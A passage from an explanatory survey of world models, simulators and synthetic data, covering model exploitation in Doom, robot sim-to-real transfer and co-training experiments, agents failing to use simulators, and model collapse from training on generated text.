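EfficientZero reached a human-level score with hours of experience rather than the years MuZero used, although it scored much lower than MuZero. Most of the entries count steps in a game or physics program as real experience, because the finished policy had to work in that program.

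Dreamer 4 still needed footage of people finding diamonds in Minecraft. Getting a diamond takes about 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no amount of practice in a model fitted only to footage of the first ten minutes would have taught it what lies underground.

### Practice that makes a policy worse

A policy trained inside a flawed model tends to use the flaws. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered it in 2018 with a task from the video game Doom, in which a player dodges fireballs for up to 2,100 steps. They fitted a model to 10,000 games of random play and trained a policy inside it. When the model's predictions were almost free of randomness, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 steps that random play lasts. The policy had learned to move in ways that stopped the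 model's monsters from firing.

Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model more random, which made the imagined game harder and its flaws harder to exploit. The policy now survived for only 918 steps in the imagined game, but for 1,092 in the real one.

More practice can make exploitation worse, because a search through many policies tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose a program compares 100 policies that all really succeed half the time, and the model's estimate for each is off by about 5 percentage points at random. The best-looking policy will appear to succeed about 62 per cent of the time, or about 69 per cent if the program compares 10,000 such policies. The extra computing raises the estimate without improving the real success rate.

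### Extra computing on the same recordings

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, tested directly whether more practice helps. Their starting point was WMPO, a method that fits a video model to demonstrations and then trains a robot policy on imagined attempts, scoring each attempt against the others as in the training of mathematical language models. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm, they let WMPO run for longer:

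| Method | Training rounds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 10,000 | 64.2% |
| WMPO | 14,000 | 65.1% |
| WMPO | 20,000 | 64.4% |
| DRILL, without new trials | 10,000 | 76.1% |
| DRILL, with new trials | 10,000 | 81.3% |

Doubling the training made no measurable difference. WMPO refits its world model throughout training, but always to the same demonstrations, so the experiment held only the demonstrations fixed. The policy had learned what it could from them with this method.

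However, the recordings contained more useful information than WMPO extracted. WMPO trains its video model to predict every pixel accurately, so an error in the colour of a distant wall counts as much as an equally large error at the gripper. The simpler version of DRILL weights each error by how often the current policy reaches that situation, how much better or worse than average the action there is, and how reliable the model seems to be. It uses the same demonstrations and no new trials in the target simulator, yet it accounts for 12 of the 17 points gained. Its pictures are less accurate per pixel than WMPO's. These results support the idea behind MuZero that a model should be accurate where it affects decisions.

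The full version adds observation. In each round it trains the policy in the model, tests it in 30 episodes of the target simulator, and adjusts the model so that training in it would have helped more. Over 10,000 rounds this takes 300,000 episodes, far too many to run on a real arm. When Kang and colleagues replaced these trials with imagined ones, the full version lost its whole advantage over WMPO, because comparing a model's predictions with themselves cannot reveal its errors.

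Predicting further ahead also took more computing without improving the result. Lengthening WMPO's rollouts from 20 to 200 steps lowered its success rate from 67 to 50 per cent. Even the full version of DRILL performed best at 100 steps.

In all of these experiments, the "real" world was a physics simulation. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a physical arm, which had to press a toaster button, fit a block into a hole, sort objects, put things in containers and move a ring from one peg to another. Every method started from 20 human demonstrations per task.

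| Method | Where the policy practised | Average success | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | On the real arm, with human corrections | 56% | 83 minutes |
| WMPO | In the world model | 69% | 547 minutes |
| WorldSample | On the real arm and in the world model | 82% | 64 minutes |

WorldSample slightly varies the movements in a real attempt and uses the model to generate a video of what would have followed. Another model classifies the generated attempt as a success or failure. The policy then trains on real and generated attempts, with generated ones making up at most 30 per cent. WorldSample needed 23,000 real steps on average, against 56,000 for HIL-SERL, so the generated attempts replaced more than half of the physical practice, and the result was better.

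The policy's success depended heavily on how it used the generated attempts. WorldSample adds them gradually, as the policy's confidence in its actions rises, and balances generated successes against generated failures. On the block task it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Without the gradual schedule the rate was 61 per cent, slightly below the 63 per cent of HIL-SERL, which used no generated data. Without the balancing it was 76 per cent. Removing both controls gave 86 per cent, more than removing either one alone, though training then took three times as many real steps. The experiment therefore shows that generated data can be useless when badly mixed, but it doesn't show what each control contributes.

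WMPO's policy reached 69 per cent without practising on the arm, beating a policy that had practised on it. But for this comparison, the researchers had already refined WMPO's world model on recordings of the arm's online practice, so the savings came from reusing earlier physical attempts.

### Agents that do not use the simulator they have

An accurate model doesn't help an agent that uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine AI models try actions in a simulator before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so none of the failures came from wrong predictions.

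Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, one did the same and two improved slightly. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. GPT-5 used it in a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 per cent overall and from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake task. Results got worse still when every model had to simulate before acting.

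The agents often replanned after each simulation without making progress. Many used the simulator to confirm one idea when they could have compared several. Tasks with more simulator calls also had lower success rates, but perhaps only because agents call the simulator more often when they are stuck.

AlphaZero searches before every move, so it never has to decide whether to look ahead. An ordinary search program with the same exact copy of the game could solve small Sokoban boards by trying sequences of moves, while GPT-5 solved 14 per cent of them. The agents had all the facts but lacked a good procedure for using them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer agents may have learned one.

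### Generated worlds

Many recent world models are adapted video generators. In 2024 Google DeepMind's Genie learned from about 30,000 hours of footage of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It inferred a small set of actions from the changes between frames, which users could then use to steer through scenes it generated. Robot models usually learn from recordings that include the commands. For *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) further trained a general video generator on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 types of robot. About a sixth of the footage came from simulators.

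Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, point out that a plausible prediction of the future is of limited value for control unless it follows from the robot's action. If a model's video shows a drawer opening whichever way the arm moves, a planner cannot use it to choose a movement.

Wang, Deng and colleagues argue that objects can appear or vanish without a cause in current world models because the models sample from patterns in their training data and do not solve the equations of physics. Of the 163 systems they checked, only six let a program look up the state of objects or their physical properties while the model runs. A physics program can report that a cup is 3 centimetres above the table, but a video model returns only a picture of the cup, so a policy's performance has to be scored separately, usually by another learned model that takes the pictures as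 input. The policy can exploit mistakes in that model too.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

The obvious test of a world model is to record a robot, give the model the first frame and the same commands, and compare the two videos. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 335 recordings of two types of robot and of human hands. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts. About 40 per cent of attempts fail in the recordings that people controlled, so a model that always shows success will do badly.

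They scored outcomes with statements such as "the green cup is in the gripper", which a vision-language model checked against the generated video. A separate score measured whether the arm and the objects were in the right place throughout. These are the results for the robot on which the researchers had collected training data specially, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole recording | Positions, first 30 seconds | Positions, whole recording |
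|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

Every model on this robot got worse over time, because errors in one generated frame carried over to the next. Cosmos 3 was second best overall for the first minute and then deteriorated quickly, so a short test would have overstated how well it does on a long task.

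The models followed the arm much better than the objects it handled. Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the position of the arm and 45 for the objects, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. All seven models showed this gap with every robot and with human hands. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but how an object such as a peach moves also depends on friction, weight and millimetre-scale details of contact, which the commands don't specify.

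In one example the real gripper misses the fruit and closes on nothing, while the generated video shows it lifting the fruit. Duan and colleagues do not say how often this happens, but two other experiments suggest that it is a general bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated videos with those in a physics simulator, for four policies on three tasks. With an ordinary world model, the relationship was roughly

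$$\text{success in the video}=0.087+0.919\times\text{success in the simulator}$$

A policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would therefore appear to succeed 18 per cent of the time, while the estimate for one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would be about right. The bias is largest for bad policies, which most need correcting. Further training aimed at this fault cut the average error from 13 to 7 points. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports a less effective fix. On ten held-out pairs of actions, it corrected three over-optimistic predictions and made one correct prediction wrong. A second training run gave a smaller improvement that could be due to chance.

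The likely cause is that people who demonstrate a task mostly do it right, so in the recordings a gripper that closes near a fruit nearly always ends up holding it. If 95 per cent of recorded grasps succeed, and the camera image is too coarse to show which ones will fail, a model that has learned the data perfectly will show a success 95 times in 100, even when the policy being tested would really miss half the time.

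Success in PrimeSim's generated videos, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.99 with success in a physics simulator. That makes the video model a good substitute for this simulator, which is useful if the video model is easier to adapt to a new task. The correlation does not show how well its results match those of real robots.

### A hundred imagined demonstrations

The most encouraging result comes from 3D World Simulator. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained the system to predict a three-dimensional cloud of coloured points and the readings of touch sensors on a robot's fingers. A program can use the points to draw the view from any camera. The system runs fast enough for a person to steer the robot's arms inside the simulation.

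The researchers collected 100 demonstrations in the model and 100 on the real robot for each of three tasks: assembling parts, folding cloth and pushing a T-shaped block into place. They trained four kinds of policy on each set and tested them on the robot. Average success rates were similar for the two sets. For assembly, policies trained on images and touch data generated by the model did much better than policies trained on real images alone.

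But the model had already learned from about 200 real recordings of each task, or roughly two hours. For a single policy, the method therefore used more robot time than the 100 real demonstrations it replaced. It saves robot time afterwards, because a second policy, a different camera position or a hundred more demonstrations need no robot. A fairer comparison would be with a policy trained directly on any successful attempts in the original two hours.

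The result is compatible with WorldOracle's, because each model here had to cover only one task in one small workspace, with objects it had seen many times. A policy that learns by copying demonstrations also depends less on whether the model predicts failures correctly. If a person steering the imagined arms folds the cloth successfully, the movements are probably close to ones that would work in reality. A policy that learns by trial and error will try thousands of odd movements and needs the model to show which ones fail.

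3D World Simulator did well at judging policies, as success rates in the model and on the robot rose and fell together across the three tasks. But the measurements are coarse because each policy had only 20 trials. Ten successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 27 and 73 per cent.

On the project's website, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn visitors who try the model that if they push the arms "somewhere the training data never went, the cloth will look strange". They also trained a version on 198 everyday objects, such as hats, ropes and soft toys, and used it to plan movements for four objects it had not seen: a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth. A model can evidently extend what it has learned to similar objects.

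### New sequences and new outcomes

A learned model reduces the need to repeat real trials. Once it has learned how a block slides when pushed from the left, a policy can practise that push in the model a million times from slightly different positions. A planner can also use the model to combine recordings. If one recording shows the way from the door to the table and another shows the way from the table to the sink, the planner can find the way from the door to the sink, although nobody has recorded that journey. Dyna crosses its maze this way, and this is why the best policy in a model can be better than any behaviour in the data.

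The steps in such a sequence still have to resemble recorded ones. Suppose a robot has handled only plastic cups, and a policy trained in its world model learns that a firm grip never drops one. The recordings don't show what a firm grip does to a thin glass. A video generator trained on internet videos may generate the right picture, since some of those videos probably show glasses breaking, but they are recordings too, and they seldom show how hard anyone was squeezing. The robot can learn how much force the glass withstands by measuring the force as it squeezes, perhaps breaking a few glasses in the process.

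A model's accuracy therefore depends on which recordings it is trained on. Xue and colleagues compared a world model fitted to human demonstrations with one fitted to the robot's own attempts during training, and tested both on other real attempts. The second model's squared error per pixel was about 65 times smaller, partly because the robot had made far more attempts than the 20 demonstrations. But the attempts also included misses, slips and recoveries, which are common while a policy is training and rare in skilled demonstrations.

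## Transfer trials: from physics simulators to real robots

A physics simulator starts from the laws of mechanics, so unlike a learned world model, it needs no recordings to predict that a dropped cup falls. It still needs values that the laws don't supply, such as the cup's weight and how slippery it is, and it has to simplify the laws to run fast. Robots trained in these simulators therefore show how much observation is still needed once the general rules are known.

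If *J* is the average reward that a policy π earns, its sim-to-real gap is

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loss from the simulator's inaccuracy. The loss depends on whether the policy relies on what the simulator gets wrong, so many errors can cause no loss, while a single wrong number can ruin a policy that depends on it.

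### Where the simulator departs from the world

Suppose a gripper holds a 250-gram cup between two fingers. Friction at each finger can support at most μ*N*, where *N* is the squeezing force and μ is the friction coefficient, so the cup stays up only if 2μ*N* is at least its weight of 2.45 newtons. In a simulator with μ = 0.5, a squeeze of 2.45 newtons is just enough, and a policy rewarded for gripping gently might settle on 2.6. If the real coefficient is 0.4, that squeeze can support only 2.1 newtons, and the cup falls every time.

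Real contact is also more complicated than this formula. Materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a surface can switch between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction law, because they have to compute it thousands of times a second. They also advance time in steps. A fingertip closing at half a metre per second travels a millimetre in a two-millisecond step, so it may already be inside the cup's wall when the program detects contact. The program then pushes the two apart with a force that has no physical counterpart.

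Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and real joints have some slack. Cloth, cables and liquids are even harder to simulate. Motors respond late, and in 20 milliseconds a foot swinging at two metres per second moves four centimetres. Motors also get weaker as the battery's voltage drops, which designers seldom model because it depends on the battery's age, temperature and recent use. A policy that uses camera images has to handle shadows, reflections and lens distortion that the simulated images lack. The simulator may also leave out things the robot encounters, such as a loose cable behind a cup.

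### Fitting, randomising and mixing

Engineers can measure some of the unknown numbers directly and infer others from the robot's movements. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, used the second method for the joints of a robot arm. They steered the real arm through one movement and recorded the commands and the gripper's path. Then they sent the same commands to the simulated arm, compared the two paths, and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. They repeated these steps until the paths stayed within about two centimetres of each other.

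One recording was enough because only a few numbers had to be estimated from it. But fitting can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. For example, no stiffness setting will reproduce the slack in a joint. The right numbers also change as parts warm up and wear.

*Domain randomisation* avoids much of the measuring. The simulator draws new values ξ for the uncertain numbers in each practice run, and training looks for one policy that does well on average:

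$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

If the cup's friction coefficient varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a policy that must never drop it has to squeeze with at least 4.1 newtons. That is enough for the real cup, whose friction nobody measured, but it is more than most cups need and might crush a paper one. A policy with memory can do better by starting to lift, sensing whether the cup slips, and tightening its grip if it does. The robot still observes the friction, but during the task instead of beforehand.

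*Co-training* mixes simulated with real data. Usually the policy learns to imitate demonstrations of both kinds, and training reduces

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{real}}$$

where each *L* is the error in predicting the demonstrator's movements and α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator.

### The hand that turned a Rubik's cube

The best-known test of randomisation is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn to turn them with a five-fingered hand without dropping the cube. It practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The simulation started with a single value for each quantity it would vary, such as the cube's size, then expanded that value into a range. The range widened whenever the network did well at its edge, so the practice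 got harder as the network improved.

On the real hand, the best policy got at least halfway through the hardest scrambles in six of ten attempts and finished two. It averaged about 27 of the 43 moves required, while a policy trained with ranges that people had chosen averaged fewer than two. The best policy had also trained far longer, so the widening ranges do not explain the whole difference. These attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the network had to estimate those angles from camera images, it finished none of ten attempts.

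OpenAI tested what the network's memory was for by erasing it in the middle of simulated runs. The next moves took longer, then the speed recovered. Apparently the network had been learning the properties of its particular hand and cube during each run.

### Why walking transfers more easily than handling

For walking, practice in a simulator is often enough. Aljalbout and colleagues credit very robust four-legged walking over difficult ground, and more recently control of two-legged robots, to simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a simulated four-legged robot on one graphics card to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Some of these successes used a little real data. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, also in Zurich,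 fitted a model of their robot's motors to less than four minutes of recordings before training the robot in simulation to walk and run.

By contrast, when Shi and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation to put objects in a bowl, it succeeded in 6 per cent of real trials. Varying the textures of the simulated table and background raised this to only 11 per cent. The same network reached 72 per cent with 50 real demonstrations and no simulation, and 81 per cent with both.

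The manufacturer of a walking robot knows the size and weight of most of its parts, and these stay the same from day to day. The ground varies, but the robot only pushes against it, and many steps will keep the robot upright. It can also sense its joints and tilt, so basic walking needs no camera. If a foot slips, the next step can correct the error, so in terms of the simulation lemma, a wrong prediction reduces future reward only a little.

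When a robot handles objects, the unknown is the object itself, and each new one has a different shape, weight and surface. The robot has to find the object in camera images and leave it in a particular state. A grip that is right for a mug may crush a paper cup, so there may be no cautious grip that works for both. Many mistakes, such as breaking an egg, also can't be undone. Opening a drawer and stacking bowls each need their own simulated objects and their own test of success, whereas a single reward for moving forward without falling works for walking almost anywhere.

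Simulation is replacing more of the real-world observation that robots need. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot take an object out of a deep bin and put it in the next one. With only simulated demonstrations of the task, the robot succeeded in 75 per cent of 20 trials, and adding a few dozen real demonstrations raised this to 95 per cent. To teach recovery, the simulator moved the object by up to 20 centimetres just as the gripper arrived. However, the researchers had scanned the real room to build the simulator, and their starting network, π0, had already been trained on recordings of many real robots.

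World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) likewise reports that policies trained entirely in simulation now transfer directly across various robots and tasks. The company builds each simulation from recordings of the physical robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. The method still needs observation, but uses it to build the simulator instead of to train the policy. This is worthwhile if one set of recordings can serve many policies.

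### What a simulated push is worth

Most current work on handling combines real and simulated data, which lets researchers estimate how much real data a given amount of simulated data replaces. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, closely studied one task, in which a robot arm guided by two cameras has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position on a table. People supplied the real demonstrations by remote control, and a planning program generated 500 or 2,000 simulated ones.

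| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly fewer, within the margin of error |

Ten real demonstrations plus simulation did about as well as 50 real ones alone, and 50 plus simulation did about as well as 150. So the simulated pushes replaced roughly two thirds to four fifths of the real ones. The last column reports the best of several mixtures, which slightly overstates the benefit of co-training, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations every mixture beat real data alone.

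Twenty trials are too few to trace a curve, so Wei and colleagues repeated the study with a second simulator in place of reality. It had different physics, lighting and shadows, and they could test each policy 200 times. Success rose with the number of simulated demonstrations and then levelled off before the maximum of 4,000. More demonstrations from the "real" simulator raised the level at which this happened. The error in predicting new demonstrations roughly followed

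$$L\propto S^{-0.332}\,T^{-0.397}$$

where *S* is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and *T* the number from the stand-in for reality. According to this formula, doubling *T* cuts the error as much as multiplying *S* by 2.3. One extra demonstration of the scarce kind is worth about 1.2 × *S*/*T* of the plentiful kind, which comes to 48 when *S* is 2,000 and *T* is 50, and to 239 when *T* is only 10. A different measure of error gives 82 instead of 48, so these rates are rough. But on either measure, simulated demonstrations lose value as they pile up.

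The policy's behaviour suggests why. Wei and colleagues found the training examples that most resembled each movement the real robot made. Most were real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated ones mattered mainly in positions that no real demonstration had covered. Once they cover those positions, adding more helps little, and the robot cannot learn from them how the real block slides.

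Making the simulated pictures look exactly like the "real" ones slightly lowered success, which surprised the researchers. The two worlds still had different physics and so required different movements, but the policy could no longer distinguish them. Adding a label that named the world restored performance. When the physics matched as well, identical pictures helped. Accurate physics alone raised success by 15.5 per cent compared with the usual simplified physics.

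### A mixture of 99 per cent

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, ran a broader set of trials, with three kitchen tasks for a robot arm and three tabletop tasks for a humanoid. They had 50 real demonstrations for each kitchen task and 20 for each tabletop task. Some of the simulated data came from existing collections of other tasks, and the rest came from simulations built to resemble the real tasks, with the same kinds of objects in different shapes and textures.

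Real data alone gave an average success rate of 45 per cent. The rate rose to about 75 per cent with the existing collections added, 81 per cent with the purpose-built simulations added, and 83 per cent with both. Closing a cupboard door, which went from one success in ten to ten in ten, accounts for 15 of the 38 percentage points gained.

In the best-known result, the humanoid moves a cup from a plate to the table. The policy, trained on 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, did best when 99 per cent of its training examples came from simulation, succeeding 95 per cent of the time. When the simulated share rose to 99.9 per cent, the success rate fell to 60 per cent.

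These percentages are easier to interpret as weights. Pooling the 1,020 demonstrations would make 98 per cent of the examples simulated. At 99 per cent, each real demonstration counts about half as much as a simulated one, if all are equally long, and at 99.9 per cent only a twentieth as much. So the experiment shows that 20 real demonstrations are valuable as long as training does not nearly ignore them, not that robots in general need 99 per cent simulation. Maddukuri and colleagues also count 90 per cent among the best settings.

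Simulation helped most where the real demonstrations had left something out. It raised the humanoid's success rate from 10 to 80 per cent with cups of new colours and other unfamiliar objects. When the researchers removed all real demonstrations with the cup in the middle of the table and then tested the robot with the cup there, simulation raised success from 43 to 100 per cent. The simulated camera view had to roughly match the real one, since leaving the simulated camera in its default position cut success in the cup task from 95 to 70 per cent. But the researchers never modelled the fisheye distortion of the robot's real camera.

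### Practising in the simulator instead of copying it

Co-training by imitation uses a simulator only as a source of demonstrations. RL-Co, the method of Shi and colleagues, also lets the policy practise there. They begin with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first imitates a mixture of 20 to 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. Then it learns by trial and error in the simulator, while training reduces

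$$L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{real}}$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the real demonstrations, much as Diplodocus tied self-play to human games of Diplomacy.

| Training | OpenVLA, average success | π0.5, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9% | 27% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% |
| RL-Co | 64% | 66% |

The two columns show results for different models, each tested on putting objects in a bowl, pushing a cube, and opening and closing a drawer. For opening the drawer, RL-Co with 20 real demonstrations beat training on 200 real demonstrations alone, so it reduced the number of real demonstrations needed by more than a factor of ten.

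Shi and colleagues tested whether practice helped only by producing better demonstrations to copy. They had a policy trained by practice generate about as much simulated experience as RL-Co had used, then trained the model to imitate it. This raised success at opening the drawer from 10 to 20 per cent, while RL-Co reached 65 per cent. The policy evidently gained from trying its own movements and correcting its own mistakes. On a harder task, fitting a two-centimetre peg into a hole 2.5 millimetres wider, RL-Co succeeded only 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for imitation.

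### Eight demonstrations for 160

The largest proportional reduction in real robot demonstrations comes from Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*. Their method, SimHum, trains a two-armed robot first on 500 simulated demonstrations and 500 recordings of people doing the same task with their hands, then on a few real robot demonstrations. In a bowl-stacking task in unfamiliar surroundings, a robot trained this way with eight real demonstrations performed as well as one trained on 160 real demonstrations alone.

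Simulation and the human recordings, which are observations of the real world, each helped the robot handle a different kind of change. Without varied backgrounds in the recordings, success against a new background fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Without simulation, the robot did much worse when the bowls stood outside the area that the people had used.

The rate of 20 to 1 also counts only robot demonstrations and leaves out the time spent recording people. Fang and colleagues could record people about five times as fast as they could steer the robot, so 500 human recordings took as long as 100 robot demonstrations. With that time included, SimHum took as long as 108 robot demonstrations to match the results of 160, a rate of about 1.5 to 1. The recording time per robot would fall if several robots used the same recordings.

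A fairer test gave each method eight hours of collection time. For SimHum, half of that time went to robot data and half to human recordings, while the simulated data was generated in parallel and did not count towards the total. Its success rate was 45 points higher than that of a policy trained on eight hours of robot data, and 35 points higher than that of one trained on robot data plus simulation. The gain is therefore large even after counting the human work, at least in new surroundings, where policies trained only on real robot data averaged 9 per cent success over four tasks with 80 demonstrations each.

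### Near misses for cars

GIGAFLOW's simulated cars received positions and maps instead of camera images. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, trained driving policies on images by altering recorded journeys:

1. A program reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions.
2. It moves the car off its recorded path, for example half out of its lane, while simulated traffic reacts.
3. A rule-based planner that knows every vehicle's exact position works out a good way to continue.
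4. The program draws what the car's cameras would have recorded, and the policy learns from the result.

One ordinary journey thus yields several simulated near misses. Adding the simulated scenes to 100,000 real ones raised the scores of four policies on a difficult benchmark by 15 to 24 per cent.

The benefit of simulated data did not shrink as real data grew. The smaller version of one policy gained 22 per cent with both 10,000 and 100,000 real scenes, while the larger version gained 12 per cent with 10,000 and 15 per cent with 100,000. This is consistent with the levelling-off in planar pushing, where the simulated data grew but the real data stayed fixed. Tian and colleagues increased both in proportion, so each new street came with its own near misses.

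The type of policy also mattered. A policy that predicts a single path got worse once simulated scenes outnumbered real ones, while one that can represent several possible paths kept improving. The training data now contained several good paths for the same situation, and a single-path policy tends to average them. Averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a path that hits the obstacle.

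None of these tests involved driving a car on a road. The difficult benchmark combines 244 real scenes with 4,164 synthetic ones, which were made with the same reconstruction technique as the training data. All four policies improved more on the synthetic scenes than on the real ones. On another benchmark, with 12,146 real scenes, the gains were only 1 to 3 points out of 100.

### Counting trials and working days

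Robot trials are slow, so most of these success rates rest on 10 to 60 attempts. Researchers would need about 330 trials of each policy to distinguish a 65 per cent success rate from a 75 per cent one. The existing trials are enough to support the large effects, but not most rankings of similar methods.

Maddukuri and colleagues tested each policy at three points in its training and reported the best result, which adds to the uncertainty. If the true success rate is 60 per cent at all three points, the best of three sets of 20 trials will average about 69 per cent. This raises the reported rates for both policies in a comparison, so it distorts the difference between them less than the rates themselves. Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per method, which leaves open how much the results would change if they trained the policies again with different random numbers.

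The tasks are also ones that people could simulate. Nearly all involve rigid objects on a table, and Maddukuri and colleagues expect trouble with liquids and soft materials. An exchange rate measured for pushing a block is weak evidence about folding laundry, where simulated demonstrations may be much less useful.

Simulated demonstrations can also take a lot of human work. For each kitchen task, Maddukuri and colleagues steered the simulated arm through 100 demonstrations, and a program generated 10,000 more by shifting and recombining the movements. They collected only 50 real demonstrations, so a stricter comparison would have given the competing policy 150 real ones. For the humanoid, the purpose-built simulations needed only ten original demonstrations per task, and adding the simulated data to the real data still raised the robot's average success from 60 to 83 per cent.

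Shi and colleagues give the clearest account of the human work involved. Building their simulator took about one working day and served all four tasks, while collecting 200 real demonstrations of opening the drawer took about two. At that rate, 20 demonstrations take a fifth of a day, so RL-Co saves about 0.8 of a day of human work on the drawer alone but needs 11 hours of unattended computing. If the other tasks are similar, all four take 1.8 days of human work instead of eight. Most of the saving therefore comes from reusing the simulator, which is easy for another drawer on the same table but much harder for a different kitchen.

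## Experiments with synthetic text for language models

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers are running short of it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing used for training grows fourfold. Nobody can build an exact simulator of human writing, because it would have to simulate the events people write about. But a language model is a world model learned from text, and it can generate as much new text as its owner will pay for.

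### Where the information comes from

Developers make synthetic text in several ways, which differ in what they can add to the text a model already has.

| Method | How it works | Possible source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A model writes text without a prompt, in the style of its training data | None |
| Rephrasing | A model rewrites real documents, for example as questions and answers | The documents, if they are new, and anything the rewriter adds |
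| Distillation | A model learns from the output of a stronger one | Whatever the stronger model learned from |
| Generating and filtering | A model writes many candidates and a filter keeps some | The filter |

Rewriting a text can make it easier to learn from, even if it adds no information. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) start with a sentence about the Delphi method, a way of polling experts that came out of the American military in the 1950s and 1960s. Their program turns the sentence into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. This format trains a model to recall the fact when asked.

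A filter that picks one of eight candidates adds at most 3 bits of information, which is enough to identify the one it picked. Those bits come from observation if the filter is a person or a program trained on people's ratings, but only from further computing if it is a proof checker.

Rephrasing easily turns into distillation or invention. When Yu and Xiong asked a small model to turn documents into questions and answers, only 34.8 per cent of the results were faithful to the document, and 57 per cent contained a wrong or unsupported answer. Training the rewriter with a reward for faithfulness raised the faithful share to 96.1 per cent, but the same program supplied the reward and measured the result. A separate check compared the names of people, places and organisations in each output with those in the document. The share of outputs where they mostly matched rose only from 62 to 76 per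 cent.

### A distribution refitted to its own samples

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse from generation to generation when each trains on the previous one's output. Researchers call this *model collapse*. The models tend to lose rare material first. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that generated text seldom contains such material, so the next model has little chance to learn it.

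A normal distribution shows the effect in its simplest form. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, draw *n* = 100 numbers, and calculate

$$m=\frac1n\sum_i x_i,\qquad s^2=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-m)^2$$

Then use *m* and *s*² as the mean and variance of a new distribution, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies this set-up with the same sample size. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so *s*² is on average only 99 per cent of the variance it estimates. The loss compounds:

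| Generation | Average variance | Variance in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

The spread in a typical run shrinks about twice as fast as the average across runs, because random errors multiply. A 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent, and a few lucky runs keep the average up. The mean also drifts at random, and in the end every draw in a run gives almost the same number, typically about one original standard deviation from 0.

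Larger samples slow the shrinking. With a million numbers per generation, the average variance takes about 700,000 generations to halve. But a large corpus does much less to protect rare facts. If a model would mention a fact once, on average, in a generated corpus, there is a 37 per cent chance that the corpus will not contain it. A later model trained only on that corpus cannot recover the fact.

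### Keeping the real text

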